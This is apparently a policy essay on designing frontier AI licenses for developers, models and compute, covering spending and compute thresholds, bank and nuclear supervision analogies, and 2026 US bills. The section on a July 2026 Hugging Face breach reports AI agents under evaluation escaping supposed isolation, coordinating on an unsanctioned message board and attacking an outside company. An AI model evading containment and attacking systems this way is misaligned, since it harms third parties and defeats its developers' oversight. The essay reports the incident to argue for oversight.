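# Licensing the developer, the model or the compute: designing a frontier AI license

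## What a frontier AI license is and what it can attach to

A frontier AI license is a government permission that a company must hold before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI systems, or before it supplies the computing power for one. Governments already require similar permission from banks, power plants, drug makers and airlines. Proposals to license AI gained momentum in 2023, when US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), written for the legal website Lawfare, examines their proposal.

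The fullest early case came from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by contributors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. It defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and testing can miss abilities that are discovered only later. A regulator that waits for proof of danger may get it only after the public has the model.

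### Permission first

Unlike the other tools a legislature might choose, a license requires the government to decide whether to allow an activity before it starts, and requires the applicant to show that it qualifies.

Reporting duties, audits, fines and lawsuits do not require a company to wait for a regulator's approval. Under a reporting duty, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a company informs the regulator and carries on. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam describes the Act's core as a duty on large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An audit duty adds an outsider who checks whether the company kept to the rules, as Illinois will require every year from 2028. Fines and lawsuits come only after a breach or an injury.

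A government that can require reports but cannot refuse permission may learn of a danger without being able to stop it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and test results. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay that followed the white paper, noted that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

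They would put the burden of proof on the company. For the riskiest systems, the developer would submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, and the regulator would probe it. They reject letting a model go ahead unless the regulator proves it unsafe, because the risks are high and the industry knows far more about the technology than any regulator does.

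A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has pitched to members of Congress comes close to that reverse arrangement. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block it. The bill would require testing and independent evaluation, but a developer that had done both could release its model without prior approval.

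The two arrangements differ most when there is too little evidence to tell whether a model is safe. In that case a license keeps the model off the market, while a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft allows its release. This situation is common with frontier models. Smith described the science of AI evaluation as being in its infancy, with even leading developers finding safety problems after release. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the company, but also a reason to worry about doing so, because if nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a regulator can refuse every model or accept paperwork in place of proof.

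Anderljung and colleagues shared some of this worry. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that licensing 2023 models could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also feared that a regulator without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies it oversees, and that compliance costs would favor existing firms.

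### How developers make a frontier model

A license has to attach to something that somebody does, so the drafter needs to know the steps.

Building a frontier model starts with a data center, which links thousands of specialized chips so that they can work on one computation. Some developers own their chips, but many rent computing power over a network, which is called cloud computing, or form partnerships with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. So the company that runs the chips is often not the company that makes the model.

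Pretraining comes next. A model consists largely of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the model can do nothing useful at first. The developer then runs vast amounts of text and other data through it, and software adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It exceeds 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, for the largest models, and several laws use a figure of that kind to decide which models they cover. A run can last months. Developers commonly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, partway through, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing the model at these points before training continues.

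Anyone who obtains the finished weights has the model without paying to train it, so nearly every licensing proposal includes security against theft.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, selected dataset to give it a particular skill or manner. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A law that licenses "a training run" must specify whether the run includes these steps. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, counts them toward a model's training compute, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

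Testing overlaps with all of this. Employees and outside specialists try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model, which is called red-teaming, and the company may already be using the model for its own work. The company can release the model through a website or programming interface, which keeps the weights on its servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which nobody can undo.

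A model's abilities also change after release. Anderljung and Korinek note that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to "think step-by-step" improved its reasoning. Developers also retrain released models and connect them to new tools. A license therefore needs a rule for such changes, or its description of the model will go out of date.

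| Step | Who acts | Permission a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data center | Cloud provider, or a developer with its own hardware | To operate a large facility or sell large amounts of computing power |
| Pretraining | Developer | To begin the run, or to continue past a checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developer, sometimes another company that adapts the model | To train further, unless the first permission extends to it |
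| Testing and internal use | Developer and outside testers | To put the model to work inside the company |
| Release | Developer | To offer access, or to publish the weights |
| Updates | Developer | To make a material change to a released model |

### Development licenses and deployment licenses

Anderljung and colleagues divide this sequence in two. A deployment license would permit a developer to release a new frontier model widely, and the developer would get and keep it by demonstrating compliance with safety standards. They compare it to drug regulation, under which a company cannot sell a medicine until it has been properly tested. Most licensing in high-risk industries is similar.

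A development license would apply earlier, and they give several reasons for wanting one as well. Thieves or insiders can take a model before release. Companies use models internally and try them out with small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company may never intend to release a model and may instead use it to produce inventions to sell. Oversight during development would also let the regulator see what is coming.

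The best-known leak they list only partly fits the first of these reasons, because the weights leaked after a restricted release rather than during training. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The leak still shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model, and a license required only for wide deployment would have come too late to prevent it.

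Other industries less often require approval at the development stage, but some do. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights and must follow special flight restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government and submit to inspections.

The white paper adds in a footnote that, at either stage, a government could license the activity or the entity. Its example conditions for a development license mix the two. Adequate security against theft and a register of safety incidents are features of a company, while a risk assessment before a new training run concerns that run. If a drafter writes "development license" without specifying which is meant, it may be unclear when the license must be renewed.

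### Separate licenses for separate companies

Both divisions leave open how to treat the owner of the hardware. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, splits the process into hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a government could require a license at each stage. In his example, Microsoft, which supplied the machines on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT, would hold a license approving its high-performance data centers as places to train models. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a frontier model in one of them. After training, it would apply for a second license to offer the model to customers.

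OpenAI could use its development license only in an approved building, and Microsoft's license would not give OpenAI the right to train anything. If a developer rented from several providers, each provider would need its own license.

Smith also mentions simpler arrangements. The law could require a single license before any frontier work, with conditions that apply through training and release. Or it could require a license only at release, but make it depend on how safely and securely the developer trained the model. The second option spares the regulator from judging unfinished work and gives developers a reason to train safely and securely from the start. But it cannot help if the model is stolen before release, and Smith warns that rules aimed only at deployment may miss risks that arise during training.

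### The firm, the model and the compute

Commercial aviation in the United States has three comparable permissions, and none substitutes for another. An airline needs an operating certificate, which depends on its crews, maintenance and management. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate for the design. An airport that serves scheduled airlines generally needs its own certificate, which covers such things as runways and firefighting. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the airlines that flew it kept their operating certificates and went on flying their other aircraft.

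A frontier AI law can make the same separation. A firm license belongs to a company and covers its frontier AI activities as a whole, so the regulator examines the company's competence, security and resources. A model license covers one training run or the release of one model, and the regulator examines that run or that model. A compute license covers the operation of a large AI data center or the sale of large amounts of computing power, and its holder may never have trained a model. (AI companies call such sellers compute providers; the big cloud companies are the main ones.)

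The comparison with aviation is weakest for model licenses. Aircraft designs change slowly, and airlines do not build the planes they fly. A frontier developer usually builds its model, runs it and changes it from month to month, so the same company would often need both a firm license and a model license, and the regulator would have many more changes to judge.

### The law as of December 2026

No government appears to require a general license to train a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but they don't need permission first. Tam describes US federal policy as largely voluntary and led by industry, and none of the bills in Congress that would impose mandatory rules has become law. But in 2026 the federal government began reviewing some models before release. Conner (2026), in *The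 Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a deployment license. These requirements do not apply to a company that trains a model for its own use.

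New York has a provision that is close to a license attached to the developer. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a required payment. Developers must renew the statement every two years. The provision has the form of a license because the developer must file before it may continue the activity, but the stated conditions are disclosure and payment, with no mention of proof that the developer or its models are safe.

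For compute, the nearest American rule is an export control. Since November 19, 2026, data centers have needed a federal license to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, whatever model it intends to train. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended licenses for large data centers in general, but the license standards would cover power, water and location, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), and the recommendation has no legal force.

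The most prominent American bill to go further, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes credentials that laboratories would need to work on advanced AI at all, which is closer to a license for the firm. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes model reviews for both development and deployment. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but with a Republican president still in office, Crowell &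 Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

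## Deciding which firms would need a license

A law that licenses companies needs a test for which ones must apply. The test can be based on what a company has built, such as a model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or on the company itself, such as its revenue or its spending on AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for basing it on the company.

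They write about regulation in general and take no position on licensing. Under their scheme, companies that meet the test might only have to disclose information, or they might face oversight as close as that of nuclear plants, which need an operating license for each site. Their argument is therefore much more relevant to which companies a licensing law should cover than to what the license should permit. A law could select companies by their spending and still require them to seek permission for each model.

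Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models, trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many tasks. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine several measures.

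### The argument for testing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin by arguing that the usual alternative, training compute, is a weak criterion. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. That same month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also do better when given more compute to work on an answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. People can also dispute how to count training compute, and states could settle those disputes differently.

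A law could instead apply to companies whose models have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is premature, because researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce evidence about the risks, so they don't want its coverage to depend on already having that evidence. A spending test avoids the problem, since a company's budget is the same whether or not it looks for dangerous abilities.

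Some risks don't come from the properties of any one model. A rival state might steal an important training method from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control. Risks can also come from a combination of models. For example, a developer might have a powerful autonomous model without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Together, the two are more dangerous than either alone.

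They find a precedent in American finance, where many firms face rules that depend on their size and type. Drug regulation instead starts from the individual product. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think a frontier developer is more like the bank, because it keeps running, changing and defending its models after release.

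The last part of the argument is practical. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. A high spending threshold exempts startups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. The regulator also does not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. It can require regular reports, plus a report of any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever the developer calls the result.

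But a dollar threshold can also become outdated. If AI budgets keep rising, a $1 billion threshold will gradually cover companies well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same complaint about compute thresholds, so they can claim at most that a spending threshold will need changing less often.

They leave some room for model-based rules. A covered company's duties can apply to particular models, and a model can even determine whether a company is covered. For example, a law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate security, governance and staff vetting across the whole company. They say such a law would keep some drawbacks of a compute threshold but could be a sensible intermediate step. Most of the laws and bills described below work roughly this way.

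### Small firms, conglomerates and shell companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending test misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. They suggest a separate regime for the companies that trail the frontier if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting infrastructure if there are not. They admit that they have no very good general answer to how to regulate these other developers.

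How much this matters depends on whether dangerous abilities stay expensive to develop. The o1-mini example supports a spending test over a compute threshold, because a company with a very large budget made the small model. But a spending test could miss a newcomer that copied published methods, since it could spend little on research after others had paid for the discoveries.

An expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 was more skeptical of company-level tests. Its June 2025 report on frontier AI policy compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (such as training compute), the model's measured performance and the model's impact (such as its number of users). The group cautioned against generic measures of company size, which ignore what is particular to AI, and preferred training compute among the cost measures, ideally combined with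 other measures. This criticism only partly applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, because spending on general-purpose AI research, unlike head count, would probably not rank a large bank above a small AI laboratory.

Conglomerates raise a difficulty that the paper does not discuss by name. Its sample test counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so the law would not cover a supermarket chain with huge sales and a small AI budget. But it would cover the whole of a company such as Alphabet, which owns Google, including its advertising and phone businesses. A drafter could license the laboratory and hold the parent company responsible for funding and security, or license the parent and limit the conditions to frontier AI work. If the laboratory uses its parent's data centers and security staff, a license that binds only the laboratory will miss much of what the regulator needs to inspect.

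A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none needs a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil, disregarding the separation between a company and its owners, or treat several bankrupt companies as one. Labor law has a test for treating nominally separate businesses as a single employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion attempt would be easy to spot.

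That answer is convincing for a group of subsidiaries under one owner. It is weaker where a wealthy investor pays for an independent laboratory without controlling it, or where two companies share the cost of a joint project. Courts also tend to apply these doctrines after something has gone wrong, whereas a company has to know beforehand whether it needs a license. A statutory rule for combining companies is safer.

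### The size tests in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The statute uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes that of the developer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same control.

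The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before the Act took effect, it was amended to use the $500 million revenue threshold instead. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two, except that it requires yearly audits. A Utah bill, HB 286, also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in yearly revenue, but it died in the state senate after the White House declared its opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

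Revenue is easy to check, since companies already record it, and a company with $500 million in sales can afford to comply. But it is a much weaker indicator of danger, because a lab funded by investors may be training a more capable model than a company with large sales.

None of these state laws licenses developers, though New York's disclosure requirement comes nearest in form.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

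The main federal proposal also takes spending into account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, with four other sponsors. One of them, Scott Franklin of Florida, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has three levels, and each adds duties to those of the level below.

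| Level | Which companies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
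| Very large frontier developer | Also had gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

For both upper levels, a company must meet both the revenue condition and the spending condition. The amounts cover the preceding 36 months, and the company recalculates them on the first day of each month. Spread over three years, $1 billion is about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. The revenue condition for large developers is less than $17 million a year, so it excludes companies that sell almost nothing but would rarely exclude one that sells its models on any scale. The government could raise all these amounts later by regulation.

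The bill defines spending more broadly than Ball and Ramakrishnan do. It includes money for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence, whether or not the work is on general-purpose models, so a car maker's research on self-driving would seem to count. Spending unrelated to frontier AI could therefore put a diversified company in a high tier, but only if the company had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

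As in California, the company adds its affiliates' money to its own, which deals with most attempts to divide spending among subsidiaries. The definition of an affiliate covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled in that way, or is under common control in that way. But read literally, this seems to omit a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well read it more broadly, but a drafter who borrows the clause should add "directly or indirectly". The definitions section also doesn't define "control", so it doesn't settle whether a large minority shareholding is enough.

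These tiers would apply too late in a licensing law. The FRONTIER Act uses past revenue and spending to classify companies, and gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer to publish its framework and register. That works for disclosure, but under a license it would let a new company do its first frontier work before it needed permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids this by including planned spending.

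### Where the FRONTIER Act uses licenses

The Act would license the outside organizations that assess the very large developers, but not the developers themselves. To become an "independent verification organization," an applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, covering its testing methods, its procedure for correcting deficiencies and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if, for example, the plan proved misleading or new technology made the methods obsolete.

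Unlike an assessor, a large frontier developer would not have to prove itself before starting work. It would need a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would list the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and it would need renewal every year. The registration provision states no ground on which the government could refuse a complete statement, and the penalty for not having a statement is $10,000 a day. The government could suspend a model in an emergency, but it would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

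The yearly auditors of large developers would not need a license either. They would need relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer.

The Act has not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the original would bar states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. She had not released the full text by November 29 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the size tiers may still change. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on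 January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

One proposal would license firms themselves. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modeled on the oversight of national banks. Every "AI company" would need a charter, from Congress if it is worth $1 billion or more and from a new federal authority if it is worth less. But the framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out, and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

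A financial threshold can also apply to a single system. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover only systems offered to third parties, so it would not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

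### Three invented companies

Suppose that Tarn, a new laboratory, has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on general-purpose AI in the past year. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has no revenue. Osgood, a department store chain, has sales of $40 billion a year and has spent $30 million on AI. It trained a small model, with 10^24 operations, to answer customers' questions. Pell has 40 employees, has spent $60 million in total and earns $5 million a year. It built on published methods to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. In testing, the model gives serious help to someone planning a cyberattack.

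| Test | Tarn | Osgood | Pell |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million, with no other condition | No | Yes | No |
| A model above 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53's test for large developers | No | No | No |
| The FRONTIER Act's test for large developers | No | No | No |
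| A capability threshold for help with cyberattacks | If its model has the ability | No | Yes |

The most surprising case is Tarn, which has spent twice the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer but remains in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. If it never releases its model, it does not have to publish the report that the bill requires at release, and its main remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents. Yet the possibility that a laboratory would keep a powerful model for its own use was one of the reasons for wanting oversight before release.

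If Tarn then earned $51 million from customers, it would become a large developer on the first day of the following month, even though its model and security had not changed. Deleting the revenue condition would close this gap. It would add little burden on small companies, because the $1 billion spending condition already excludes them. Replacing "and" with "or" would be a worse fix, because any company with a model above 10^26 operations and $50 million in sales over three years would then become a large developer, however little it had spent.

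Osgood shows why a law should not use revenue alone to decide which firms need a license. Nobody gains from licensing a department store because it has a chatbot, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude such companies by applying only to those that have trained a frontier model.

Suppose Osgood buys Pell, and Pell trains a new model above 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, Pell would count as a large developer because Osgood's sales would be added to its own. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not, because the two companies together have spent far less than $1 billion on AI. The bill might not even combine their spending, on a literal reading of its affiliate definition, because Osgood owns Pell directly.

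Before any such purchase, the capability threshold is the only test in the table that would cover Pell, and only if someone evaluates its model. A spending threshold of $50 million would also cover Pell, but it would include many companies whose models have no such capability, and the regulator would have to examine them all to find the one whose model does.

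## Testing whether a firm is fit to hold a license, and supervising it

After a law settles which companies need a license, a regulator still has to decide which of them should get one. It uses a fit-and-proper test to assess whether a firm and the people who run it are competent, honest and adequately resourced. The regulator then supervises each firm that passes for as long as it holds the license. Banking and nuclear regulators have done both for decades.

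### How Britain licenses banks

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to take deposits from the public as a business without authorization. A new bank applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, which needs the consent of a second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to approve the application. The bank must meet "threshold conditions" when it applies and at all times afterwards. It needs enough capital and ready cash for the risks it takes, and staff and systems to manage those risks. Its ownership and structure must not prevent the regulators from supervising it properly. It must also be "fit and proper", which covers the honesty and skill of its managers.

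The regulators approve individuals too. Before 2016 they scrutinized people mainly when they took up a post, and a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that the system did little to establish who was responsible for what afterwards. The senior managers regime, which replaced it for banks, ties each top job to a written statement of responsibilities. A bank cannot appoint a chief executive or a head of risk until it has satisfied the regulators about the candidate's honesty, competence and personal finances. If the bank later breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulators can penalize the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had first voted to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect.

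Supervision continues through regular financial reports, visits and interviews. The regulators can order a bank to pay for an investigation by an outside expert, whom they may choose themselves. Anyone who wants to buy 10 percent or more of a bank needs their approval first.

### How nuclear operators keep their licenses

A British nuclear site license covers one company at one site and cannot be transferred. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the company's organization as well as the plant. The company must employ enough qualified people to understand the plant's safety for itself, even if contractors do much of the work.

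The license carries 36 standard conditions. They require the company to run the plant within limits drawn from its safety case, report incidents, and assess in advance any reorganization that could affect safety. The company must also appoint a safety committee with at least one independent member, and tell the regulator if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and must approve any transfer of control of a license. It also licenses the people who operate the reactor controls, after a written examination and a practical test. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that US nuclear rules also require security clearances for staff.

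### The same questions for an AI developer

A regulator could adopt much of this with little change, but the parts that matter most for frontier AI are the hardest to copy.

| What the regulator examines | In banking or nuclear power | At a frontier developer | Accepted yardstick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Past offences, false reports | Accuracy of incident reports and published test results; record of keeping safety commitments | Yes for false statements, no for abandoned commitments |
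| Responsible people | Approval of each senior manager | Approval of the executives in charge of security, testing and internal use | Yes |
| Ownership | Approval of large shareholders | The same | Yes |
| Board oversight | Independent directors, a risk committee | A committee that receives safety and audit reports | For its form only |
| Authority of safety staff | Head of risk with access to the board; nuclear safety committee | Power to delay a training run or release | For its form only |
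| Security | Site guards, vetted staff | Protection of weights and training methods; vetted staff | Partly |
| Resources | Capital ratios | Staff, time and computing power for testing | No |
| Control of dangerous work | Operating limits, approval of unusual tests | Limits on internal use, isolation of risky tests | No |

Security has the best technical starting point. General information security standards already exist, and in 2024 researchers at RAND proposed five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. But no regulator has said which level a developer must reach, or when.

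An organization chart can show that the head of safety reports to the board, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for a chief risk officer, but not whether anyone listens. To find that out, an examiner would need to read the records of past disputes and see whether an objection ever delayed a launch. Following the British nuclear rule on rejected advice, a license could require the developer to notify the regulator whenever management overrules its safety staff. It could also require notice before the company abolishes a safety committee or a similar internal check, since Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer might do this secretly.

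A firm's resources are harder to assess. International rules set the minimum capital a bank must have relative to its risks. Nobody has a comparable formula for the resources needed to test an AI model, and requiring a fixed percentage of spending would be arbitrary. Records of what happened under pressure would be more useful, such as how often the company released a model before its evaluators had finished their planned tests.

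How to control internal use is the least settled question. A developer may let a model write code, run experiments or trade on financial markets long before any customer can use it. The regulator needs to know what the model can access, who monitors it and how quickly someone can stop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed why those questions matter before a model's release. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that the attackers were probably its own agents, which are AI systems that pursue tasks by themselves using software tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had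 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. A license required only for release would therefore not have prevented the breach, which harmed a company outside the laboratory.

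A firm license would at least have given a regulator the right to ask beforehand how OpenAI isolated such tests and how soon it would notice an escape. Nuclear regulators routinely ask such questions, with good reason, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test. An American nuclear plant that wants to run a test outside its safety analysis must first determine whether it needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. A frontier license could copy that rule for evaluations that encourage a model to attack computer systems.

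The incident is weaker evidence that supervision would have worked. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents contained and still missed the escape for a week. An examiner with no accepted standard for containment might have approved the same arrangements. A license for each training run could also have set conditions on testing, if it lasted beyond the run.

Drafters can easily exclude this kind of accident from a law. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, counts only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That breach began inside such a test. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar exception for models that deceive their developers, but the House bill has none for loss of control or for harm from a catastrophic risk, which is better. If a law must exempt testing, it should exempt only behavior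 that stays inside the test environment.

### Who examines the developer

Three American documents from the summer and fall of 2026 answer this differently, and none of them would make developers obtain a license.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that gives the job to the government. It would cover any company that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would have to publish a safety framework for five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. For each risk, the framework would state how the company tests for it, what result triggers a response, and when the company tells the government.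 The company would also name an officer responsible for carrying out the framework.

Federal examiners would then ask separately whether the company does what its framework promises and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards, which the regulator would update periodically and could not lower. The second question matters because a company that can rewrite its promises can always comply with them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports asking both, arguing that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

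A standing team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would inspect each developer, and other government staff would test its models. An incident report or a whistleblower complaint could lead to an extra examination.

ARI also tries to fill the gap on internal use. Every quarter, companies would file confidential figures on how far they have automated their own research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of results that a person checks. They would report a major change within four business days. These figures can be audited, which makes them better than a promise of "human oversight", but no one yet knows what share of results a person needs to check.

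ARI would not require the company to wait for approval, but it would require every framework to set out the conditions for stopping work. It also says that development or deployment should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The effect would be close to that of a license, because doubt would count against going ahead. The blueprint leaves open who may raise such a dispute, and a law would have to settle that. A true firm license would also require the first examination before the first frontier training run, whereas the duties ARI proposes begin once the run is under way.

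The FRONTIER Act assigns the same two questions to private organizations. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. For a very large developer, a licensed verifier also judges whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and can see unredacted records at any time, as Trahan's office explains. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

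The bill's test for "adequate" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This would be difficult for a private verifier to judge, since it would have to work out, for example, how much medical research makes up for a small chance of a biological attack. The test also sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would fail a less useful one.

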